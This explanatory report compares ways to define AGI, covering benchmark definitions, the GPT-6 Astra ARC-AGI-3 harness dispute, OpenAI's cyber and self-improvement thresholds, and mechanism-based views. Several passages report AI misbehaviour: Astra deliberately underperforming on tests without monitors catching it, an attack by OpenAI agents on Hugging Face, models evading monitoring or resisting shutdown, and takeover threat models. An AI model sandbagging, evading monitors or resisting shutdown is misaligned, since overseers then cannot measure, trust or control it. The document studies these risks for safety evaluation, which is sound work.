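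According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel have criticised the choice between "narrow" and "general". They prefer five degrees of generality based on the number and variety of tasks a system has mastered. This seems sensible, because a system that is competent at half of all office work fits neither label well.

In March 2026, Google DeepMind published a plan for the missing test. Burnell, Yamamori and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Progress Toward AGI*, divide cognition into ten faculties, including attention, learning, memory, reasoning and social cognition. Testers would give the same private tasks for each faculty, under the same conditions, to a system and a large sample of people. They would report the percentage of people the system beat on each faculty, and an independent party would audit the tasks and the results.

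Burnell and colleagues did not test any real system this way, because good tests did not yet exist for several faculties, including learning and metacognition (a system's knowledge and control of its own thinking). Many of the good tests that did exist were public, so models might have seen the answers in training. The levels could therefore be checked only in principle in early 2026.

The plan also changed which people systems would be compared with. Burnell and colleagues would use a representative sample of adults who had finished secondary school, whether or not they had the skill being tested. Most such adults cannot program, so a system that programs poorly would beat the median of this sample but fall well short of the median programmer. Both comparisons are reasonable, and the choice between them could determine whether a system passes.

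### A score out of 100

*A Definition of AGI* (Hendrycks, Song and colleagues, 2025) defines AGI as AI that is at least as versatile and skilled in its thinking as a well-educated adult. Its 33 authors include the AI pioneer Yoshua Bengio, the former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist known for doubting claims about language models. Their agreement is some evidence that people with different expectations of AI can settle on a single test.

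The definition relies on the Cattell-Horn-Carroll theory of human abilities, which underlies most modern intelligence tests. Psychologists developed it by giving people many mental tests and analysing which scores tended to rise and fall together. The theory places general intelligence at the top, broad abilities such as reasoning and memory below it, and dozens of narrow abilities at the bottom. One standard version lists sixteen broad abilities. According to *A minimal dynamical model of human-AI cognitive coevolution* (2026), Hendrycks and colleagues leave out six that are mainly physical or sensory, such as smell, touch and movement, and base their ten abilities on the rest.

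Each of the ten is worth 10 points, and a system is AGI if it scores 100.

| Ability | What it covers | GPT-4 (2023) | GPT-5 (2025) |
|---|---|---|---|
| General knowledge | Common sense, science, history, culture | 8 | 9 |
| Reading and writing | Decoding words, understanding and composing text | 6 | 10 |
| Mathematics | Arithmetic to calculus | 4 | 10 |
| On-the-spot reasoning | Solving unfamiliar problems | 0 | 7 |
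| Working memory | Holding and changing information in mind | 2 | 4 |
| Long-term memory storage | Learning and keeping new information | 0 | 0 |
| Long-term memory retrieval | Recalling knowledge fluently without making things up | 4 | 4 |
| Visual processing | Understanding and making images and video | 0 | 4 |
| Auditory processing | Speech, rhythm and music | 0 | 6 |
| Speed | Doing simple tasks quickly | 3 | 3 |
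| **Total** | | **27** | **57** |

The score for each ability is the sum of scores for narrower abilities. Reasoning, for example, is worth 10 points: 2 for deduction, 4 for induction, 2 for understanding what other people believe, 1 for planning and 1 for working out an unstated rule from feedback. GPT-5 scored 7 out of 10, with full marks for deduction, beliefs and planning, half marks for induction and none for working out the rule. It scored zero for memory storage, which means it could not, for example, summarise the end of a story someone had shown it the day before.

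Hendrycks and colleagues specify tasks without tying them to a fixed set of questions, so anyone can test a system by hand with whatever good examples are available. Developers cannot simply have a system memorise the answers, but two examiners may arrive at different total scores. Aguilera Briones still rates the definition high for testability, generality and its choice of comparison, and partial for autonomy and stability.

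In October 2025, Hendrycks and colleagues thought a score of 100 was unlikely within a year. The following August, their project's website still listed only GPT-4 and GPT-5. A definition of this kind could help settle arguments about newer models, but only if somebody keeps running the tests.

### GPT-6 Astra and the two setups

OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra on 3 September 2026. At a news conference that day, OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, suggested that people might one day date the creation of AGI to about that time, adding "I think it might be about this model". Live Science's *OpenAI claims we've entered the AGI era* attributes the stronger claim, that the AGI era had begun, to OpenAI representatives in general.

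Much of the argument concerned ARC-AGI-3, a test from the nonprofit ARC Prize Foundation. *GPT-6 Astra scores 62.7% on interactive reasoning benchmark, near-perfect with custom adapter* (Buntz, 2026) describes it as a set of unfamiliar games without instructions. The AI has to explore each game, work out its rules and goal, and plan its moves. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports two results for the same model, 62.7% and 99.9%.

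The two runs used different harnesses, the software that connects a model to a test. The harnesses differed mainly in what Astra could carry over from one step of a game to the next. ARC Prize's standard harness let Astra keep notes it chose to write. The "Provider Adapter" also kept Astra's hidden reasoning between requests, and condensed the conversation when it became too long.

The adapter made more difference than the amount of reasoning. With reasoning turned off, Astra still scored 96.7% on the adapter, according to TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model*, 34 points more than its score on the standard harness at maximum reasoning. The adapter run also cost less, about $19,000 compared with $26,000. OpenAI had noticed the effect before. Its *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), published in July, reports that the earlier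 model GPT-5.6 Sol solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model on the official leaderboard had got past the first.

News coverage often compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%. TNW, which had printed the comparison itself, later pointed out that Sol's figure came from the standard harness. On that harness, the score rose from 7.8% for Sol to 62.7% for Astra, which is still a very large improvement. The adapter cannot explain all of the improvement either. If OpenAI's tripling of Sol's score started from the same 7.8%, Sol would have reached only about 23% with the better settings.

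The right score depends on the question. Comparing companies requires the standard harness, because rival developers cannot use OpenAI's adapter. The adapter score better shows what Astra can do at its best, since a system that fails only because its software discards its reasoning may succeed as soon as somebody fixes the software. The higher score is surely more important for safety.

The designers of AGI tests also disagree about which software counts as part of the system. Burnell and colleagues would test the whole system, including its built-in tools, though they admit this is rather like saying a person becomes more intelligent when handed a calculator. Hendrycks and colleagues regard long transcripts and external search as "capability contortions", strengths that developers use to cover for missing memory. A definition is fully checkable only if it says which software belongs to the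 system.

ARC Prize's president, Greg Kamradt, says in OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* that the model effectively reached "human parity on the benchmark", using fewer actions than the median human tester on 96% of levels. But he also wrote, according to Live Science, that ARC Prize was not claiming Astra was AGI and had made clear when it launched the test that a perfect score would not prove this. Unlike the world, the test's games are closed and predictable. Marcus also disputed that Astra was AGI, the Spanish newspaper Expansión reported in September.

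The episode supports checkable definitions more than it might seem to. People on all sides accepted both scores and could explain exactly why the two differed, but they had not agreed beforehand which tests, in which setup, a system had to pass to be AGI.

### Passing without the ability

A machine may pass a test such as the bar exam without having the ability that passing would indicate in a person. Aguilera Briones notes that a century of experience with human tests makes the procedure reliable but doesn't show that it measures the same thing in an AI. Morris and colleagues had a similar worry, and wanted tasks that resemble things people value in real life.

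That advice contains the best reply. The closer a task is to the ability being tested, the less likely a system is to pass without having the ability. If the task is to remember a client's instructions for a week and follow them without a reminder, a system that reliably does it has the ability, at least for clients and instructions like those. The reply is weaker for an ability like "reasoning", which no single task fully covers.

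One online critic of *A Definition of AGI* thought its line between real abilities and workarounds was arbitrary. The critic asked why a model may write out long chains of text to make up for weak logic if using search to make up for a poor memory is cheating. The critic also imagined an AI made of four parts that were each stupid alone but together thought as well as a person. An examiner who switched some of the parts off would wrongly fail it. The critic has a point, and people who define AGI by what a system can do, regardless of how it works inside, should probably judge the whole system.

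Developers can also train towards a test. Hendrycks and colleagues say AI companies sometimes inflate their results by training on questions very similar to those in the test. A subtler practice is to run a test repeatedly with slightly different prompts, software or computing budgets and publish the best score. Live Science reports that Anka Reuel and Mike Hardy of Stanford suspected OpenAI of doing this with Astra after it revised several published figures. A draft that journalists received before the launch gave the ARC-AGI-3 score as 98.6% rather than 99.9%.

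Testers can help protect a test by keeping its questions private, rewording them, writing new ones, and having outsiders check the results. But when the questions are private, the public can't inspect them and has to trust whoever runs the test.

Training towards a test is also less of a problem when the test is very broad. A student who has practised until they can solve any new problem on the syllabus has learned the subject, unlike one who has only memorised last year's exam. Similarly, if a developer trained a system until it could do any new task an examiner set, across the whole range of educated human ability, the fact that it had been trained for the test would be a weak objection.

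### Chosen weights and chosen tasks

The weight given to each ability is a matter of judgment. Hendrycks and colleagues say they gave all ten abilities 10 points each to reward breadth, and that other weights could be reasonable. Changing the weights can change the total considerably. GPT-5 would score 74% if knowledge, reading and writing, and mathematics counted for 20% each and the other seven abilities split the remaining 40% equally. It would score 51% if memory storage alone counted for 20% and the other nine split the rest equally.

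*A Coherence-Based Measure of AGI* (2025) objects to adding up the scores. A person with an extreme deficiency in one ability usually has serious trouble functioning, so a total should reflect the gap instead of letting strengths elsewhere offset it. The paper compares models under a range of rules for combining the scores. Under a strict rule such as the geometric mean, which multiplies the ten scores together and takes the tenth root, GPT-5's zero for memory storage would reduce its total to zero. Hendrycks and colleagues also warn that a system with 90% overall and zero for memory storage would have a kind of amnesia, and they recommend publishing all ten scores.

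Whether a system counts as AGI depends on which tasks are on the list and how well it must do each one. The weights don't affect this, and neither does the way the scores are combined, because a system that scores 100 has full marks in everything and would score 100 under any weights and either way of combining the scores. The weights do matter to people who use the total to judge how close AGI is.

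Majumdar (2026), in *The Relativity of AGI*, argues that such choices are unavoidable. The paper, from January, holds that a claim that some system is AGI has no definite meaning until someone specifies a family of tasks, how often each task comes up, how to score performance, and what resources the system may use. One measure of how general a system is would then be its average score,

G_μ(A; B) = E_{τ∼μ}[Π(τ, A; B)],

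where A is the system, B is its budget of time, memory and computing power, τ is a task drawn at random from the distribution μ, and Π is the score on that task.

Suppose a system does every task perfectly except those that depend on something it learned last week, on which it scores zero. Its average would be 95% at an employer where 5% of tasks are of that kind, and 60% at one where 40% are. With a pass mark of 90%, the same system would be AGI for the first employer but not for the second.

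Majumdar also argues that arbitrarily small changes in the tasks can overturn the result. How much this matters depends on what counts as small. When scores run from 0 to 100%, replacing one task in a hundred can lower the average by at most one percentage point, which changes the result only for a system close to the pass mark. But slightly rewording every task could greatly lower the score of a system that relied on the original wording. This is a good reason to test with varied wording, as Hendrycks and colleagues recommend.

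Majumdar also concludes that no computable procedure can correctly decide, for every possible system, whether it is AGI. Testers don't need such a procedure to get good evidence about a particular system. With 1,000 pass-or-fail tasks drawn at random from an agreed distribution, they could usually estimate the system's success rate to within about three percentage points.

Majumdar says that claims about AGI are undefined until people fill in the details, not that they are false. Supporters of checkable definitions can welcome this, since they are asking for those details. But it also means that whoever chooses the tasks has a good deal of power over the answer, which is the reason for Aguilera Briones's audit.

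### How good the human should be

People who agree to compare machines with humans still have to decide which humans. Majumdar considers "human-level" useless as a theoretical standard, because people differ so much and no person is good at everything. For practical purposes someone can pick a group, but the choice between ordinary people and the best experts could change the date at which a machine counts as AGI by years.

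A writer on an online forum complained that definitions of AGI had become absurdly demanding. To do "anything a human can do" on a computer, an AI would have to match Einstein at physics and the leading expert in every other field, which no human has ever done. The writer thought that any definition of general intelligence should include at least the average person. They also thought a lower bar was safer, because people who keep refusing to call anything AGI may fail to notice how fast the machines are improving until it is too late.

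One reader replied that a definition of AGI that most humans would meet is a bad one. The most interesting things humanity does are done by people with unusual abilities, the reader argued, and a machine with average ability would pose few of the dangers long discussed under the name AGI. Anyone who had read that AGI would kill everyone would naturally take the word to mean something capable of doing so. The writer answered that most of those warnings were about superintelligence, which already has its own name.

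An AI of average human ability at everything would be no threat to humanity, but no AI is likely to be average at everything. Today's models are far above most people in some areas and below them in others, so a model that reached the ordinary human level in its weakest areas would be far beyond it elsewhere. *From AGI to ASI* gives this reason for expecting the first AGI to be superhuman at many tasks. A definition that requires only average human ability may therefore pick out a more formidable system than the word "average" suggests.

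Another participant suggested comparing AI with the median person after a month's training in each task. Most people in the world do not know the rules of chess, yet an AGI should surely be able to play a reasonable game. Training people first would avoid giving a machine credit for beating those who had never tried the task, though it would be expensive.

The levels let people use more than one threshold. Morris and colleagues expect most concerns about existential risk to arise at the Virtuoso and Superhuman levels, and they think the risks below Expert come more from what people do with AI. A regulator could prepare for Competent systems and reserve its strictest rules for Virtuoso ones.

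Even a well-chosen threshold for AGI would leave out some dangers. Hendrycks and colleagues define several kinds of AI that could arrive before or after AGI, including AI that can engineer a pandemic, AI that can carry out complex cyberattacks on critical infrastructure, and AI that can sustain and defend itself indefinitely. A system could do the first two and still be unable to remember what someone told it yesterday. OpenAI rated Astra "critical" for cyberattack ability before people began arguing over whether the model was AGI.

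## The case for thresholds on specific dangerous capabilities

OpenAI formally rated GPT-6 Astra "Critical" for cyberattack ability, and that rating affected how the company had to guard the model and who could use its full capabilities. OpenAI never formally claimed that Astra was AGI, as Business Standard pointed out at the launch.

The rating is an example of a dangerous-capability threshold, a stated level of one harmful ability at which set precautions apply. Like supporters of a catastrophe-based definition, people who favour such thresholds start with the disaster they fear. They then work out which abilities an AI would need to cause it and test for each one separately. They can do this without settling what general intelligence is or waiting until somebody gets hurt.

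### From a feared harm to a precaution

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), which the company applied to Astra, starts from "severe harm", meaning the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. This is far less than human extinction, so the thresholds should catch much smaller disasters than most catastrophe-based definitions would.

The next step is a threat model, a step-by-step account of how a system could lead to the harm. For example, to break into well-defended software, attackers often need a zero-day, a flaw that the software's makers don't know about. Such flaws are scarce, but an AI that could find and use them by itself might let one person or a small group break into military or industrial systems. The AI might also break into OpenAI's own systems.

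OpenAI derives the required ability from this account. A model is Critical if, with suitable tools, it can find zero-days of every severity and turn them into working attacks on many hardened, real-world critical systems without human help. It is also Critical if it can devise and carry out a new kind of attack on a hardened target given only a general goal. The level below, High, covers models that can automate whole attacks on reasonably well-protected targets, or automatically find and exploit flaws useful in real operations.

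OpenAI then tests for the ability in two ways. Automated tests measure proxies for it, and the company decides beforehand what score would suggest that a model may have reached a threshold. "Deep dives" gather more evidence, for example by having experts work with the model or asking outside organisations to evaluate it. The testers use a version of the model that almost never refuses, with the best settings and software available, because a determined attacker would look for ways round the refusals.

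An internal Safety Advisory Group weighs all the evidence, rather than letting a score decide automatically, and makes a recommendation that OpenAI's leaders can reject. If a model is High, OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. If it is Critical, OpenAI also needs them during development, and must halt further development until it has specified what safeguards would be adequate.

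### Abilities and results

Most of these thresholds describe what a model can do, but the ones for AI that speeds up AI research partly describe what has happened.

| Threshold in OpenAI's framework | What puts a model over it | Ability or result |
|---|---|---|
| Biology and chemistry, High | It can help someone with basic training make a known weapon | Ability |
| Biology and chemistry, Critical | It can help an expert develop a highly dangerous new threat, or can make a biological threat by itself when connected to equipment | Ability |
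| Cyberattack, High | It can automate attacks on reasonably protected targets, or the discovery and use of flaws | Ability |
| Cyberattack, Critical | It can attack many hardened systems without human help, or devise new attacks from a general goal | Ability |
| AI self-improvement, High | It helps as much as giving every OpenAI researcher a very good mid-career engineer as an assistant | Result |
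| AI self-improvement, Critical | It is a superhuman research scientist, or it has produced a new generation of model in a fifth of the time this took in 2024, for several months running | Either |

Nobody can confirm that a threshold based on several months of faster progress has been met until the acceleration is well under way. A definition that requires an actual catastrophe has the same weakness. OpenAI calls the faster-progress threshold a lagging indicator and pairs it with the superhuman scientist, which testers could in principle recognise earlier.

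In May 2026 OpenAI published a second document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*, to explain how its practices fit new laws in California and the European Union (OpenAI, 2026). It describes the cyber risk differently, as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated attacks, for example by making them easier for newcomers or more damaging. This wording is closer to what the public cares about, but a tester would find it harder to apply than a list of things the model can do, because the damage an attack does also depends on the victims' defences.

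### The thresholds in 2026

The cyber threshold came into use quickly. In December 2025, OpenAI began planning as though each new model might reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). One of its models had scored 27% on a set of hacking exercises in August, and another scored 76% in November. In February 2026, OpenAI released the first model it treated as High.

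On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out the Critical level for Astra. The assessment was preliminary, not yet a classification, as Help Net Security's *OpenAI locks down Astra over potential critical cyber capabilities* (2026) reported. OpenAI nevertheless tightened security, started monitoring everything Astra did as an agent, and paused any internal work on it that did not meet the new standards.

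Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) disclosed that the company had paused some training of its newest models for two weeks. It cited the evidence about Astra and a July attack by other OpenAI agents on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, as the reasons. OpenAI's largest planned training run remained on hold until 28 August.

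OpenAI classified Astra as Critical on 1 September, and its *Path to Astra* (2026) describes the evidence. Astra scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can build attacks from known flaws. Because Astra might have seen those flaws in training, OpenAI built a new test from 20 serious flaws that had only recently become public. All were in V8, the part of Google's browser that runs code from web pages. Astra did much better on this test than GPT-5.6 Sol, and during it also found and used two zero-days, which are flaws the software's developer doesn't yet know about.

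Experts also had Astra work on a hardened browser and a hardened operating system. It built an attack that escaped the browser's protections and ran commands on the computer when the browser opened a single file. In the operating system, it combined several flaws to give an ordinary user account full control.

OpenAI released Astra two days later but limited its most advanced cyber abilities to a small group of testers. Astra refused 91.5% of a set of prompts designed to trick the model into giving forbidden help with hacking, compared with 59% for Sol. Because Astra did not refuse the rest, OpenAI also relies on separate programs that look for misuse. OpenAI judged that these protections together reduced the risk enough for release.

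It is debatable whether OpenAI obeyed its own rule about halting development. In the 2025 document, OpenAI specified no safeguards for the Critical level but said it expected to update the document before any model reached that level. On a strict reading of the rule, OpenAI should have stopped development until it had specified those safeguards. In practice, it stopped some work, continued smaller projects under tighter controls, and used the announcement that classified Astra as Critical to describe the safeguards it considered necessary.

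By November the rating had come to determine mainly who could use a model. CNA's *OpenAI launches GPT-6 Cyber with 'Critical' cybersecurity rating* reports that OpenAI released a model built to find and exploit flaws, rated it Critical, and offered it to a few vetted customers. OpenAI said the model had helped develop working attacks on 948 flaws in Linux, a widely used operating system, and that 588 of those flaws were previously unknown. Finding flaws can also help defenders repair them, and OpenAI had reported 304 critical findings to Linux's maintainers with proposed repairs.

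Other ratings fell between two thresholds. Notebookcheck reports that Astra remained at High, below Critical, in biology and chemistry. In its September card for Claude Opus 5.5, the document describing that model's safety tests, Anthropic likewise treated the model as having reached one chemical and biological threshold but not the next. A verdict on whether either model was AGI could not have conveyed which thresholds it had reached.

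### What "cannot rule out" means for a test

In August, OpenAI said it could not tell from testing whether a model had a particular ability. Such answers are likely to become common, because it is much easier to show that a model has an ability than that it lacks one. One successful attack on a hardened browser is strong evidence that a model can attack hardened browsers, but a failed attempt shows only that the model failed with those tools, those instructions and that much time. OpenAI therefore treats any one-time measurement of a model's abilities as a lower bound.

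The size of the test matters too. Suppose a model fails all 20 tasks drawn at random from the attacks that matter. At 95% confidence, its true success rate could still be as high as about 14%, and a real attacker can try many times.

Developers can therefore clear a weak model with some confidence but not one close to the threshold, and they have to decide what to do while in doubt. If precautions apply only after someone has demonstrated the ability, a company may continue normally with a dangerous model. Applying them until someone has shown that the ability is absent will sometimes hold back a harmless one. OpenAI took the more cautious course, starting stricter controls 25 days before it classified the model as Critical. Sometimes holding back a harmless model seems reasonable when the danger is measured in thousands of deaths.

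But the caution makes the threshold less like a checkable definition, because competent people could all accept that OpenAI was unable to rule the ability out and still disagree about whether Astra had it. Even the September rating involved a good deal of judgement. The threshold's wording refers to "many" hardened critical systems, while the expert tests OpenAI described covered one browser and one operating system. OpenAI said it based its conclusion on the evidence as a whole. A critic had complained in *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* that the High cyber threshold "sounds pretty vague" and the Critical one "extremely high".

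Models may also deliberately underperform on tests. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) reports that when testers pushed Astra to do worse than it could, it did so without the monitors catching it. The *Preparedness Framework* lets testers allow for this by assuming a cautious upper estimate of what the model would have scored without underperforming. That is sensible, but the more often testers have to do it, the more often they will be unable to rule out that a model has reached a threshold.

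### Danger before generality

The main reason to use specific thresholds is that an AI's abilities may be so uneven that it becomes dangerous before it becomes general. When computers first beat the best chess players, the players probably still had better intuition for the game, but the computers won by searching a huge number of moves. Programs that could beat the best human players at the board game Go later turned out to have a weakness that even intermediate players could exploit. Anyone who had studied only the weaknesses of these chess and Go programs would have badly underestimated them.

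Astra shows this unevenness. Business Standard reports that it scored 41.4% on AutomationBench, which tests whether a model can carry out multi-step office procedures, and 59.3% on a broader set of realistic office tasks. It would therefore fail fairly often if a company gave it all its office work. Yet it was also the first model OpenAI considered able to break into many well-protected systems by itself.

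If the precautions had depended on whether Astra was AGI, nobody could have said whether they applied. A definition that requires a perfect score on every mental ability would probably have excluded Astra. A definition based on the ability to cause a catastrophe would also have excluded it unless it could overpower humanity, which nobody has shown. Precautions tied to either definition would have allowed OpenAI to release a Critical model without special safeguards.

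This argument is limited because hacking falls far short of taking over the world. Astra shows that an AI can become capable of severe harm before it is general, but it doesn't show the same for extinction. Causing extinction might require planning, persuasion, scientific skill and access to factories, and an AI that had them all might be general by most definitions. People who care only about extinction still have reason to support a cyber threshold, because a model that can break into hardened systems is harder to confine. Such a model might also gain enough influence over the physical world to threaten people long before it could do most human jobs.

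AI research may be another route, because a system that automates most of it could speed up automating the rest. OpenAI monitors self-improvement partly because it might produce new abilities faster than people could find and control the new risks.

### Threats that nobody listed

The thresholds cover only dangers that somebody has thought of. OpenAI tracks a danger closely only if it meets five conditions: there is a plausible way for the harm to happen, the harm would be severe, it was not already possible without advanced AI, it would be immediate or impossible to reverse, and people can measure the relevant ability. Nuclear weapons are on a secondary list, partly because nobody can study the subject fully without classified information. Requiring measurability makes the thresholds usable, but it also means that the company may watch a danger less closely because it is hard to measure.

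In *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks*, Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) assessed the published safety frameworks of twelve AI companies. Most had the same weakness, scoring close to zero on commitments to look for previously unknown risks.

Companies can add to their lists of dangerous capabilities, and expert testers who explore a model freely may find abilities that no one asked about. OpenAI's secondary list already includes a model's ability to copy itself and resist shutdown, to undermine its safeguards, and to deliberately do badly in tests. These replies are fair, but they depend on people continuing to look for new dangerous abilities.

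A general measure could provide a second line of defence. In November 2026, The Vanguard USA's *OpenAI's Pachocki Proposes Perplexity as AI Safety Metric* (2026) reported a proposal by Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, to base shared limits partly on perplexity, which measures how badly a model predicts text. If a text has N pieces and the model gave probability p_i to the piece that actually came at position i, its log-perplexity is

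L = −(1/N) Σ ln p_i,

so a lower figure means better prediction. On text from OpenAI's own code, GPT-3.5 scored about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91. Pachocki wrote that powerful abilities in cybersecurity and mathematics had emerged below 0.8, and that OpenAI expected more between about 0.68 and 0.7. Developers would agree not to go below a certain figure until they could understand and monitor AI better.

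Such a limit could apply to a model whose particular dangers nobody had foreseen, but it would not identify those dangers. Pachocki also acknowledged that letting a model reason at length makes it more capable without changing its perplexity, and that companies test on different texts. OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future* therefore recommends using perplexity "alongside other evaluations", and would make the first limit depend on whether people can still monitor the models. OpenAI thus wants a general limit in addition to specific thresholds like those it applied to Astra.

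### Dangers that come from a combination

An AI might stay below every threshold and still be dangerous because of how its abilities work together. Suppose an attack requires breaking into a network, deceiving an employee and avoiding detection. A company sets a threshold of 90% success for each skill, and its model succeeds 80% of the time at each. The model reaches none of the thresholds, but if the steps are independent, it will complete the whole attack about 51% of the time.

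The natural reply is to test the whole attack. OpenAI's cyber thresholds do this to some extent, since they cover end-to-end attacks. OpenAI also identifies one dangerous combination of capabilities in its framework. A model that is rated High in cyber ability and can act for long periods without direction might get past OpenAI's monitoring, and the company could then lose track of every other risk.

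Testing whole attacks covers only the combinations of abilities that someone has thought to test. Ten separate abilities make 45 pairs and 120 groups of three. Evaluators can reduce the number by using a threat model to identify which abilities a particular disaster would require. This is practical for cyberattacks and biological weapons, where experts know a good deal about the steps, but much less practical for a takeover.

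### Companies that set their own thresholds

AI companies mostly write their own thresholds, test their own models and decide what the results mean. Stelling and colleagues scored the twelve frameworks on 65 criteria they adapted from risk management in industries such as aviation and nuclear power. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted the best practice of its peers on every criterion would have scored 54%.

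Vague language was one reason for the low scores. Companies wrote that they "may consider" important steps such as pausing development, and used words like "severe" without measurable conditions. Some commitments had weakened over time without clear justification. Stelling and colleagues scored only what companies had written, so a company's actual conduct might be better or worse than its score suggests.

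Semafor reported in February 2026 that Anthropic, the company with the highest score, had dropped its pledge to pause development whenever its safeguards were inadequate, and would no longer pause if it lacked a significant lead over a competitor. OpenAI's framework also allows it to lower its safeguards if a rival releases an equally dangerous model with weaker ones. OpenAI must announce the change, remain more protective than the rival, and judge that the overall risk will not meaningfully increase. Even with those conditions, companies following such a rule could lower their standards in turn, each citing the one before.

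OpenAI's 2025 document contained no standard for Critical safeguards, so keeping it unchanged would have made nobody safer. The timing of the revision is more worrying, because a company that rewrites its rules after assessing its newest model knows which wording would let it release that model. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) shows that OpenAI was still rewriting its rules on 18 August, after it had concluded that Astra might already be Critical.

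The thresholds had some effect. OpenAI gave its flagship product the most serious rating available and delayed parts of its training and release. It says tightening security caused "great cost and delays" to its research. A company that cared only about appearances would have chosen an easier course. But the public has to rely largely on OpenAI's account of the tests and safeguards. Outside evaluators could check that account if they had access to the model before release and could publish their findings without the company's permission.

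## The case for a definition by mechanism, and the case for dropping the word

Thane Ruthenis, who writes about AI risk, thinks a language model that was scaled up enough might kill everyone and still not be AGI. He cares about how a system reasons, and he doubts that tests alone could show this. Others think the word "AGI" now causes so much confusion that people should stop using it.

### AGI as one way of reasoning

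In *A Case for the Least Forgiving Take On Alignment* (2023), Ruthenis argues that general intelligence is a single property that a system either has or lacks. With it, a system can work out how any unfamiliar environment behaves, form new concepts to deal with it, and use them to pursue a goal. People can do this. The same person can learn chess, chemistry and politics, although the rules of one are little help with the others.

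Ruthenis compares this with a property of computers called Turing-completeness. A machine that has it can carry out any computation, given enough time and memory, while one that falls just short cannot. The requirements are quite simple. He thinks general intelligence may be similar, in that there is one basic way to be generally capable and people have found it.

Ruthenis suspects that language models, by contrast, do everything, even philosophy, by drawing on an enormous stock of methods without ever making a new one. If you tell a model that "vulpnftj" equals −1 and ask for 3 + vulpnftj, it answers 2, although it has almost certainly never seen that variable before. He thinks the model already has a method for equations and just plugs in the new name.

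If so, tests reveal little, because a model that plays a new game well may be combining what it knows about two similar games. It would be convincing if an AI invented a new field of science on request, but Ruthenis thinks an AI able to do this could already defeat humanity.

This is a serious weakness in a definition. In 2023 Ruthenis accepted that a machine that outwitted its keepers and took over the world would surely be AGI, though that evidence would come as late as under the event version. By September 2025, in a comment under Zvi Mowshowitz's *Yes, AI Continues To Make Rapid Progress, Including Towards AGI* (2025), he no longer treated even the power to destroy humanity as proof. To confirm that a system was AGI, someone would have to look inside it, and in 2023 he thought nobody had the tools to recognise general intelligence there.

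### What depends on the difference

Ruthenis's 2025 comment began the debate about extinction-capable software. The writer who proposed the extinction condition asked him why he defined AGI by its internals. He answered that people distinguish a mathematical function from its Taylor polynomial, a sum of simple terms that imitates the function near a chosen point. For example, near zero,

sin x ≈ x − x³/6 + x⁵/120.

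At x = 1, the polynomial and the sine differ by about 0.0002. At x = 6, the polynomial gives 34.8, while the sine of any number lies between −1 and 1. Someone who checked only small values might think the two were the same. Adding more terms extends the range over which the polynomial imitates the sine, and Ruthenis thinks enlarging a language model similarly extends the range over which its imitation works.

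He expects an imitation of general intelligence to differ from the real thing. It might need far more computing power for the same results, be very good at some problems and very bad at others depending on its training data, or be unable to move into new fields without help. It might also lack the sudden jump in ability that he expects once a system acquires general intelligence.

The most measurable prediction is about the length of the tasks AI can complete, which METR expresses as the time a skilled person would need. Some forecasters expect each doubling of this length to take less time than the one before, because someone who can manage a one-year project needs few new skills to manage a two-year one. Ruthenis thinks this acceleration is likely if language models are acquiring the general skills people have, but that the doubling time could stay the same indefinitely if they are only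 imitating those skills.

If the length of the tasks doubles every four months, it grows about a thousandfold in 40 months. If the first doubling takes four months and each later one takes 10% less time than the last, the length grows without limit as the 40-month mark approaches.

*METR Time Horizons* (2026) estimates that growth has sped up from about threefold a year before 2024 to about tenfold. But it predicts that growth will slow again in 2026 or 2027, once reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) uses a large share of computing budgets and companies can no longer increase it so quickly. Ruthenis's prediction of steady growth assumes that companies keep increasing their inputs at the same rate, so faster growth from a burst of extra training spending would not refute it.

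He thinks an imitation could still kill everyone because it might only have to be good enough. He asks readers to imagine an enormous flowchart that lists every possible series of observations and the action a general intelligence would take in response to each. An infinite flowchart would behave exactly like an AGI, although he denies that it would be one. A finite flowchart would make mistakes, but a large enough one could imitate an AGI well enough to destroy humanity.

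Ruthenis doubts that developers will have enough computing power for this. He compares language models to Cyc, a project whose staff tried to build a general intelligence by entering knowledge by hand. They spent $200 million and 2,000 person-years recording about 30 million statements, but Cyc never became able to teach itself. AI companies now pay experts to write examples for models to learn from, which he regards as the same approach on a larger scale. In 2025 he put the chance that language models would transform the world or kill everyone at about 20%. *A Bear Case* (2025), which he wrote earlier that year, predicted that no known method of improving AI would lead to AGI.

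He accepts that policy should be largely the same whether a lethal system is a real AGI or an imitation. Researchers can therefore reasonably study the mechanism if it helps them predict what AI will do next, but it is a poor basis for deciding when to take precautions.

### Whether generality is one thing

The writer who proposed the extinction condition doubted that there was one correct way to think, and replied that "generality" might be a loose name for several qualities, each a matter of degree. The writer would have found it more beautiful if thinking were one thing, but thought the evidence was against it.

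Part of that evidence was the no-free-lunch theorems, which show that no learning method beats any other when averaged over every possible problem. A method that does better on some problems must therefore do worse on others. The theorems are weak evidence against Ruthenis, because most possible problems have no pattern and nobody will ever face them. One method could still be best for real-world problems, and Ruthenis argues that the world is full of regularities that a general reasoner can use.

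The history of AI is a better argument against him. A commenter on his 2023 essay pointed out that people once thought logic, planning, strategic games, language and art each required some core of general intelligence, but engineers built machines that could do them without finding such a core. The commenter also used the comparison with computers against him. Some extremely simple systems are Turing-complete, so if general intelligence has a similar threshold, AI may have crossed it decades ago.

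Ruthenis replied that if general intelligence didn't exist, people should find some animals' behaviour impossible to understand. An octopus, for example, might succeed by a plan no human could follow. In fact, people can always work out what an animal is doing and why. This is some evidence that human thinking is unusually broad, but it doesn't rule out other ways of being as broad, and a machine built from many specialised parts might be one.

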